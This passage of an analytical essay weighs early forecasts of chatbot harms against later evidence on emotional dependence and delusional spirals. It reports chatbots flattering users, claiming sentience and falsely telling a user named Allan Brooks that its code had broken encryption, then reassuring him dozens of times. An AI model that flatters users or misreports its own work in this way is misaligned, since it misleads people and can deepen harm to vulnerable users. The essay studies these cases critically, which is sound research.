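The discussion that follows covers the therapist but not the friend. Because the chatbot sounds human, users may assume that it has empathy, a stable identity and the ability to reason. They may then rely on it for psychotherapy and come to harm, or use it for something it can't do and be disappointed. Both problems arise because the chatbot isn't good enough. But someone can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that does exactly what they hoped, because it comforts them so well that they stop looking for comfort elsewhere.

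Weidinger and colleagues knew much of the relevant psychology. They cited a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, which found that people respond socially to a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is a program. If so, reminding users that they are talking to software may not be enough to protect them. They also quoted Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental-health company Woebot, who said that stigma often keeps people from sharing their problems, and that removing the human removes that stigma. In another experiment, people disclosed more about themselves to a humanlike chatbot than to a machinelike one.

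These findings suggest that lonely or ashamed people would be especially drawn to chatbots. The paper treated the findings mainly as a privacy problem. A company that learns what its users think and feel could use the information for surveillance or for "the creation of addictive applications". The passage doesn't otherwise mention addiction.

A little later they compared chatbots with the programs that recommend online videos, which earlier research had found to cause excessive use. If developers tuned a chatbot to the same measures of success, its users might also spend more time on it than they wanted and feel worse afterwards. This is a real mechanism, similar to the one Barnes described the same month, but it explains only overuse, which is one part of emotional dependence. The grade is therefore "listed", though a reader who thinks overuse is close enough to dependence will want to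 raise it.

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that research on how people interact with powerful language agents was "sparse". This was partly because a few laboratories and application developers controlled access to the models, and specialists in human-computer interaction could seldom get it. Weidinger and colleagues asked for more of this research and for ethnographic work, in which researchers observe how people use a technology in their own surroundings. If more people had done such studies in 2021, they might have found some of the behaviour that Barnes learned about from Replika's users.

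The survey's limited scope also played a part. It warned that some risks would appear only with time, and it excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, risks tied to specific applications, systems that combined language with images or robotics, and the working conditions of people who label training data. These limits were sensible for an already long document, but they could have excluded companion apps. Such an app is a specific application, and a chatbot able to hold an absorbing conversation for hours could have seemed several years away. The survey did say that language models were expected to make "companionship agents" possible, but it said little about what living with one would be like.

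They noted that a program which always chooses the most probable next word can entrench the most common view. Their concern was for people that view leaves out, such as families without a married mother and father, and they didn't discuss what would happen to users' own writing. Homogenisation therefore counts as "listed". A Stanford report of August 2021 used the word "homogenization", but for the way many products were coming to depend on the same few models.

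### What the tests measured

Researchers also had few tests that could have detected harm to a user. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, examined 17 existing tests for harmful output. The paper came out after the cutoff, so it isn't a forecast, but most of the tests it covers were in use by 2021. The possible victims included the people the text was about in 14 of the 17 tests, and the reader in only four.

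Most of the tests used sentences, tweets or single questions and answers, and only one used conversations with a chatbot. Short samples work for stereotypes, because an insulting sentence is insulting by itself, and a habit of calling every doctor "he" will show up over many samples. A delusional spiral may contain no single message that looks alarming, so a test would need a long conversation and a judgement about the person's state at the end of it.

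### What other researchers had learned to worry about

By 2020 the ethics community's concerns had spread to NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, which that year required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Most authors worked on technical subjects and had little practice at this. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The average statement was 169 words long, and about one in ten authors or teams in effect declined to write one, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. In a separate survey, the great majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statements.

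The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The other statements mostly covered a few familiar topics. "Privacy" appeared 403 times across the collection, "biases" 334 times and "fairness" 243 times.

Word counts can mislead here because "bias" also has a purely statistical meaning. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) avoided this problem in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* by reading 300 of the statements and sorting the effects they described.

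| Effect discussed | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and employment | 6.3% |
| Media, including fake news | 6% |

Nanayakkara and colleagues' other categories were generalisability, accuracy, interpretability and making technology available to more people. None covered effects on a user's feelings or relationships. This is limited evidence that researchers overlooked those effects, because the categories came from recurring topics, and an isolated remark about lonely users would not have produced one. Also, only 35 of the 1,898 papers gave natural language processing, the field that includes chatbots, as their main subject, and someone improving an optimisation method had no particular reason to think about companionship.

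The statements do show which harms a researcher would think of in an hour. By 2020 these included privacy and bias, a considerable success for the people who had campaigned about them. A harm nobody had campaigned about was unlikely to come up. Bender and colleagues had noticed that audits for bias have a similar problem, because auditors have to know in advance which groups a model might treat unfairly and will miss any they haven't thought of.

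In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge the statements, especially as the organisers had given authors little guidance.

### Had the warnings come true?

Some of the people who wrote the parrots paper thought that events had largely proved them right. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a web page about a March 2023 event held by Gebru's research institute, states that many of the harms in the paper, "and more", had occurred. Its first example, the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content, was a serious harm, but the paper hadn't forecast it, and DeepMind's survey had deliberately left such work out. The claim is much stronger for the second example, the engineer who claimed that chatbots were sentient. Fifteen months before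 Lemoine spoke publicly about LaMDA, the paper had explained why a reader would sense somebody behind a fluent text. It did not say that anyone would believe the program was conscious, or what that belief might do to them.

Bender was more reserved in the September 2022 slides, two months before ChatGPT's release. She said that the development of large models had not slowed down. She answered "Yes, but…" on whether documentation of data and models had become more common and whether people were more aware of the risks, and "Of course not" on whether technology companies had cooled the hype. The slides review whether anyone took the paper's advice. They don't check its forecasts one by one, and a company can ignore good advice without the predicted harm following.

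Critics have concentrated on the phrase "stochastic parrots". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique has been refuted on some interpretations but still holds on others, and that people talk past each other because nobody defined it clearly. The post accepts that many of the paper's points were important and that its case was reasonable for the models of its time. It also discusses a later defence by Mitchell, who distinguishes language models from complete "AI systems", does not apply the phrase to the latter, and values it as a guard against humanising AI. The post agrees that humanising AI is a problem but doubts that the phrase was originally meant to prevent it.

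The charge that ethics researchers underrated the technology is partly fair as a criticism of their forecasts of harm. Most of the harm described in the parrots paper comes from text that is prejudiced, abusive, mistranslated or written to defraud people. Someone who expects models to remain poor at conversation will look for harms of that sort, and will have less reason to ask what happens when a chatbot is excellent company. DeepMind's remark about a model that is right 99% of the time shows that ethics researchers could think about the dangers of a good product, but DeepMind applied the idea to factual accuracy and not to companionship.

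This criticism weakens the forecast about readers the least. People who read a mind into the clumsy text of 2021 would do so more readily with a fluent model that remembered what they had said. If Bender and colleagues underestimated how good the models would become, their warning applied to more people than they expected.

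## What did the sceptics forecast?

Several well-known scientists outside the ethics community agreed with Bender that language models understand nothing. Some added that progress would stall or that fear of powerful AI distracted people from real problems. They wrote at length about the models' limitations but seldom discussed who might be hurt, and their forecasts of harm are mostly remarks in arguments about something else.

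### Words without a world

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article on how GPT-3 continued short stories they had begun. In one story, you are thirsty, you have a bad cold, and you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 wrote that you cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit.

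Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words follow one another but nothing about juice, doors or courts. Phrases about death often follow phrases about thirsty people who can't smell their drink, so death was a probable continuation. A person would have considered whether either juice was poisonous.

The test was small, and OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Rewording a question could change the result. When they presented the juice story as a quiz about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly classified the drink as safe. Optimists took such successes to mean that the model had the knowledge and the original wording had failed to draw it out. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. I think their reply holds up well as a warning about harm, because someone worried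 about a drink will ask in their own words and probably only once.

Marcus and Davis returned to the subject in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), a response to the Stanford report on models that serve as the basis for many products. One of their examples was a test by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, in which the older model BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". They concluded that such models were closer to parlour tricks than to intelligence.

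### Progress that would stall

More text would not fix the fault if it came from learning from text alone. *GPT-3, Bloviator* states that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a Facebook post that October. According to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), he compared trying to build intelligent machines by enlarging language models with trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes. The planes might break altitude records, but reaching the moon would need a completely different approach.

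On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to check them every year until 2050. His latest annual review is *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. In the middle of 2026 he scored the last of the predictions dated before 2030 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | Date he gave | His own verdict |
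|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | In a laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right, judged early |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open |

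The first verdict is generous, because Brooks had expected something to replace deep learning, and instead a form of deep learning took over. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and Brooks himself describes language models as networks of this kind with more layers. He does admit he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. The phrase "no earlier than" also favours a sceptic, because the forecast stays correct for as long as the event hasn't happened.

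The second verdict, by contrast, may be too harsh. Brooks marked himself down because chatbots had no proper memory of past events, but by January 2026 several could save details from one conversation and use them in another. Either way, he had expected a good conversational program to spread quickly, since many homes already had smart speakers to run it on. None of the 14 predictions in his AI table is about a harm, so he gets "absent" for all three harms, much like Saatchi with his Virtual Beings.

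Several of the sceptics' claims about capability are now out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that these models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database, so even converting 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner was a problem. Chatbots now look up the exchange rate and do the multiplication. LeCun had called GPT-3 "not very good" at dialogue, but Brooks, still a sceptic in 2026, wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had gone well past the old comparisons with the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He also acknowledged real progress in programming, which he called a narrow but high-impact use.

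Some answers had improved before ChatGPT existed. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, a blog post from March 2022, describes asking GPT-3 again about a supposed correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier rambled about the prices of corn and krill, but now it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. OpenAI had made models trained on human feedback its default two months before, which may explain the change, though the post's title suggests another possibility, that the company corrected particular answers.

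LeCun's comparison with the moon is harder to score. He gave no date and didn't say what would count as arriving.

### What the sceptics would rather people worried about

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave some animals that desire because it helped them survive. AI systems have no such history, so they need not want power, however intelligent they become. This is a good answer to the fear, familiar from films, that robots will rebel, but it doesn't address Cotra's 2021 argument that training itself can produce the wrong goal.

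Zador and LeCun thought the fear of a takeover distracted people from "the very real risks of AI". They listed new kinds of warfare, lost jobs, wider inequality and failures of systems that lives depend on. None of these takes place between one person and a chatbot. They also mentioned "unknown unknowns", which is too general to count as a prediction.

In August 2019 Davis told Long (2019), who was interviewing people with relatively optimistic views for the research group AI Impacts, that autonomous AI had less than a 1% chance of being one of our major problems within two hundred years. But none of the sceptics' texts discussed here from before the cutoff contains a numerical estimate of the harms the sceptics did expect from language models.

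### Dangerous advice

Marcus and Davis made one forecast of harm that follows directly from their view of the models. They expected a program that doesn't understand what it writes to give dangerous advice. In 2020 they told readers not to trust GPT-3's advice about mixing drinks. In 2021 they cited the medical test, also used by Weidinger and colleagues, in which GPT-3 encouraged suicide. They wrote that its quirks were fine for party games but "dangerous when anything real is at stake". The forecast counts as "explained" because they gave a mechanism, that the model produces probable words without knowledge behind them, and identified people seeking medical help as possible victims.

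The sceptics' forecast came true in part. The article *AI Turns Deadly* describes a New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe chatbot, which returned a recipe for lethal chloramine gas when a user entered water, ammonia and bleach. Hardly anyone would enter bleach by accident, so the chatbot lacked a safeguard but was unlikely to poison anyone. I am more worried by the article's other example, AI-generated plant guides sold on Amazon that misidentified poisonous mushrooms, because a forager would have had no reason to suspect them. Brooks describes lawyers whose chatbots had invented precedents for their briefs. But the models also became much more accurate, and such mistakes became rarer than the sceptics had expected.

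In the remark about party games, danger depends on the subject of the conversation, so medicine is risky and chatting for fun is safe. This leaves out dependence, because someone who grows dependent on a chatbot may never ask it for medical advice.

Summers-Stay came closer to the problem with a comparison that Marcus and Davis quoted. He likened GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. They used this to warn against taking medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. Such an actor will also keep playing along when his partner takes the scene somewhere strange, much as a chatbot does in a delusional spiral. Marcus and Davis didn't draw this conclusion, so the grade for delusional spirals is still "absent".

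### Did anyone say that few people would confide in it?

None of the sceptics discussed here said that few people would confide in a language model or rely on it. That conclusion turned out to be wrong, but it is easy to draw from the claim that a model does not understand. The closest any of them came to stating it was LeCun's remark, also reported by The Next Web, that GPT-3 was "entertaining, and perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". He was writing about creative work, answering questions and the route to intelligent machines, and did not predict how many people would confide in a chatbot.

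The study he cited in support makes the conclusion look doubtful. For *Doctor GPT-3*, which LeCun had read in draft, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire of the medical technology company Nabla tried the model on a range of healthcare tasks. It offered a 7 pm appointment to a patient who had said 6 pm was the limit. It found a patient's $10 charge for an X-ray in a four-page table but could not add up the charges for several examinations. Yet in the same passage as the exchange about suicide, they called listening to people's problems "probably one of the best use cases" for GPT-3 in healthcare, and pointed to the success of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. They also thought GPT-3 seemed ready to keep burnt-out doctors company at the end of the day.

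Other evidence was available from relatively simple programs. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, someone who had built chatbots at a company called Cognea recalled that people volunteered "deep secrets", including details of their love lives and passwords. The company could get people who had been using a program for a few seconds to spend an hour or more a day with it. A listener can be comforting without getting anything right, but most tools are useful only if they work accurately, which may be why it seems natural to infer "little use" from "no understanding".

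Several sceptics expected people to trust machines too much. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* that the real danger was overestimating what machines comprehend and giving them authority too early (quoted in Maden, 2024, *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*). He wanted people to ridicule software for having needlessly humanlike voices and manners, and wanted anyone who built an AI that impersonates a human to go to prison.

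Gary Smith made the same point with an experiment in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think* (Oxford University Press, 2019). He invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and assigned each person random spending in 100 categories. By chance, those without heart attacks had spent more on small appliances and household paper. He argued that a person would laugh at this result but a computer would treat it as a real pattern, and people who couldn't see how the computer reached its conclusion might follow its advice.

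Dennett and Smith were right about misplaced trust, but they were thinking of people who hand over decisions, such as a diagnosis or a loan approval. Their texts don't discuss emotional dependence, and none of the sceptics' texts discusses homogenised writing.

### Marcus's forecast of a death

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, Marcus wrote a prediction for WIRED, which published it that December. He expected the first death linked to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide, to happen in 2023, and warned that the cause would be hard to prove.

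Within months, such a death was reported in Belgium. A man known as Pierre had killed himself after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on the open-source model GPT-J. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations. Marcus wrote in his newsletter in April 2023 that nobody could fully establish the cause and that the man was clearly vulnerable already, but that the chatbot might have contributed.

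Marcus wrote the prediction almost eight months after the cutoff, so it doesn't change any grade. It still counts in the sceptics' favour because it was public, had a date and could have failed within a year, and because it grew out of the concern about suicide that he and Davis had published in 2021. But it was fairly easy to fulfil, since one reported death among a very large number of users was enough. In 2023 Marcus also ranked bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots as a lower risk than misinformation, cybercrime and disruption to employment. He did expect more incidents, perhaps hundreds or thousands, and in a later post, *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he counted at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI.

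Marcus's main explanation in 2023 was that the chatbot was incompetent. Any professional, he argued, would have recognised the danger in Pierre's last conversation and urged immediate care. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why Pierre kept talking to Eliza for weeks. A reader of the newsletter asked what the chatbot had done differently from Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774. Marcus had already partly answered this in the post, where he wrote that "the intimacy that people develop with chatbots matters".

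## Did anyone foresee delusional spirals?

Marcus thought nobody could fully establish what part a chatbot had played in the Belgian man's death. A Canadian case two years later is much better documented, because the user gave journalists his entire conversation.

### Allan Brooks and the formula

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed his conversation with ChatGPT for The New York Times, and DT Next republished their article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

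Brooks's spiral began on 6 May with a video about pi that his eight-year-old son wanted him to watch. He asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and the conversation moved on to physics. When he said that current models of the world seemed to have too few dimensions, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, regards that reply as the turning point. ChatGPT had been fairly straightforward and accurate until then, but now it began to flatter him. It called a vague idea of his about numbers and time "revolutionary". At midnight, eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people who had changed the world without formal degrees, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

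Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT, which he soon named Lawrence, wrote programs to crack the encryption that protects payments worldwide. When they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao later looked at the formulas and programs for the journalists and found that they mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with looser ones. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, didn't have the training to notice.

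After the false success, Brooks believed he had to warn people that he could break encryption. He sent messages drafted by Lawrence to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. Lawrence told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". From then on, Brooks could take either a reply or silence as confirmation of the theory.

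Brooks kept doubting the theory and asked Lawrence for a reality check more than 50 times, but always in the same conversation, and it reassured him every time. Meanwhile he skipped meals, slept little and smoked more cannabis than usual. He finally described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He then confronted Lawrence, which stopped defending the theory after a long exchange.

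Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. It was a delusional spiral either way, but the disagreement affects case counts, because a hospital's records of psychosis would include Brooks only on Vasan's view.

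### How agreement compounds

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) trace the first step in a delusional spiral to the people who rate a model's answers. People like information that fits what they already believe, and they tend to reason their way to comforting conclusions. A rater comparing two equally good answers will therefore lean towards the one that matches their views, and training on human feedback passes this preference to the model.

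Training can turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, which makes the odds 55 to 45. In the standard form of the method, a fully trained model's odds of agreeing are its original odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to some power. Developers set the power when they decide how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. With a power of 10, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time will now agree 88% of the time. Developers can limit the habit by also rewarding something else, such as accuracy, but the result then depends on the balance between the two rewards.

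The second step happens during the conversation. A chatbot generates each reply by continuing the text so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has called an idea revolutionary, a reply that treats the idea as revolutionary fits that text better than one that questions it. Toner describes chatbots as "improv machines", much as Summers-Stay in 2020 compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor.

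Hill and Freedman gave other chatbots up to 20 messages from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both went along with the story, as ChatGPT had. But Gemini had rejected the same theory when Brooks presented it in a single message in a new conversation. The test was small and used only one conversation, but it suggests that earlier messages can affect a reply more than which company made the chatbot.

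Starting a new chat may not help much. In February 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over from one chat to the next, and according to DT Next, reports of delusional conversations seemed to increase at about the same time. OpenAI has since acknowledged that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Dohnány and colleagues compare the result to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. They tried to reproduce the loop with two copies of the model GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with varying levels of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. The copies talked for ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 simulations, each copy's paranoia increased the other's. This is only weak support, because no human took part and the researchers had told the chatbot copy to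 adopt one of six manners, some of which encouraged paranoia.

The user's need for an explanation often contributes to the spiral too. People in the early stages of psychosis have strange experiences and want to know what they mean. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that they often turn to search engines, which chatbots can now replace. A search may turn up pages by people who see things differently, but a chatbot starts from the user's own account.

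*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about people who aren't psychotic. Most of us drop a strange idea when our friends laugh at it or change the subject. But when someone talks mainly to a chatbot, it repeats the idea back in a slightly stronger form. Alexander suspects that some people then enter a second loop, in which an exciting belief keeps them awake and the lack of sleep makes them more delusional.

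### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A week before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT for being too agreeable. It had released the update to its GPT-4o model over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

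OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May describes several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In 2021, Barnes had advised companies against training on naive customer feedback.

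OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it is sycophantic. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off". None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results. It decided to release the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

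According to the same account, the safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. Brundage and colleagues had limited their 2018 report to malicious use too, and by 2025 the same emphasis determined which faults could delay a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made advice on deeply personal matters a primary focus, because it had seen much less of this use even a year earlier.

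The withdrawn update cannot explain what happened to Brooks, because his conversation started after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. That version was less fawning, but it still told him more than 50 times that his discovery was real.

### Inside the chat logs

One transcript can't show whether other spirals follow the same course. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using a chatbot. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label each message. In 560 checks, the model's labels matched the majority judgement of human readers 77.9% of the time.

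Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether AI is sentient. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, but they also found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5.

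The order of the messages is more informative than the totals. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to become romantic.

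Moore and colleagues put sycophancy at over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another, but their count includes summaries of what the user had just said, which a good listener also gives. They also report that chatbots encouraged users who voiced violent thoughts, giving the rate as 33.3% in one place and 17% in another. Even the lower rate is alarming, though it comes from only 82 messages.

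The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of people who had talked to a chatbot for just as long without harm. Their percentages therefore describe what happens during a delusional spiral, and we can't use them to estimate how many users enter one.

### How common are they?

Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, they found 28 whose psychosis was linked with using a chatbot, or about one in 7,700 (0.013%). JAMA Psychiatry published the study in October 2026, and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises it.

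The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how the researchers found these patients. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT", excluded patients whose main diagnosis didn't include psychosis, and had three raters read the notes of the rest. Another 17 patients had used chatbots without apparent harm. A further 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. People can form delusions about a technology they have only heard of.

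The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 chatbot cases and was mainly the object of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms. But 61% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but didn't use it. A chatbot may therefore matter most while an illness is developing and the patient is still trying to make sense of it.

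Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was available for about 23 of the 40 months covered by the study, so at a steady rate we would expect about 16 cases in that time. The excess could be due to harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy. A simpler possible explanation is that more people were using chatbots by then and more doctors had thought to ask about them.

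The study covers a single hospital system and uses ratings that nobody has validated clinically. It probably undercounts, because it can only find patients whose doctors mentioned AI in their notes. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* describes a Danish search of about 54,000 patients' records that found 38 patients whose notes suggested harm from a chatbot. That rate is higher, but the 38 cases include harms other than psychosis. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous says he expected a wave of such patients at his clinic after reading the news stories, but did not see one.

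OpenAI's estimates appear to be much higher. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show possible signs of distress in a given week. The last column multiplies each share by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
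| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are not counts of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Someone with schizophrenia who mentions hearing voices while asking for a recipe could appear in the first row. The rows also overlap, because one person may show several signs. OpenAI warned that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It chose to accept some false positives to miss fewer real cases. The figures may also be biased in the other direction. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. The October post did report that a new model gave far fewer bad answers.

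Alexander tried to reach people who might never see a doctor. He asked readers of his blog, without telling them the subject in advance, whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 close contacts, for a total of 623,400 people, which gives a rate of roughly one in 8,000. He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year.

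He checked the method by asking how many of the same contacts were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the true rates. This supports the number of contacts, but it is weaker support for the psychosis figure, because people who know their friends' names may not know what those friends say to a chatbot.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to involve delusions. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 there was a major risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen people had no known risk factor and had only become somewhat eccentric, for instance by adopting a theory about crystals. Only six had gone from no known risk factor to what looked like full psychosis, which is why Alexander's strict estimate is one in 100,000 a year. His looser rate is close to Vanderbilt's, but the similarity means little because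 his covers one year among readers' acquaintances and Vanderbilt's covers more than three years of psychiatric patients.

### Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

The transcript clearly shows that ChatGPT shaped Brooks's beliefs. He supplied a loose idea about numbers, but ChatGPT made up the successful attack on encryption, and that led him to fear for the world's security. We can't tell from the transcript whether he would have become unwell that month in some other way.

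Causation may also run in the other direction. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little, has many ideas and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Long sessions could then be an early symptom of mania that doctors mistake for its cause. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. She was also taking a stimulant and sleeping badly, either of which can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot.

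Research is still thin, and none of the studies compared similar people who did and didn't use chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users. The evidence that chatbots make existing delusions worse is fairly good, because the hospital records, the chat logs and the survey all support this. It is much less certain that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, and the survey and the Vanderbilt records both suggest that they seldom do.

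To be right, a forecaster therefore needed to predict only that an agreeable chatbot would strengthen false beliefs over a long conversation, especially in people who were already vulnerable. They did not need to predict widespread madness.

### Weizenbaum's "quite normal people"

The earliest candidate is Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that he had not realised that "extremely short exposures" to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Apprich quotes the sentence in *Talking Machines*, and many articles about AI psychosis now present it as a prophecy.

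Weizenbaum probably didn't mean delusion in the clinical sense of a fixed belief that doesn't change in the face of contrary evidence. A few minutes with a program would seldom produce one. According to Confluence, a journal at New York University, he was most struck by how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with a computer that they treated as a person. The delusion was that ELIZA understood them. The clinical reading has some support, since he had reported in 1966 that some people were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. But ELIZA mostly turned its users' own statements into questions, so it could not have offered anyone a theory of numbers or told them that a spy agency was watching.

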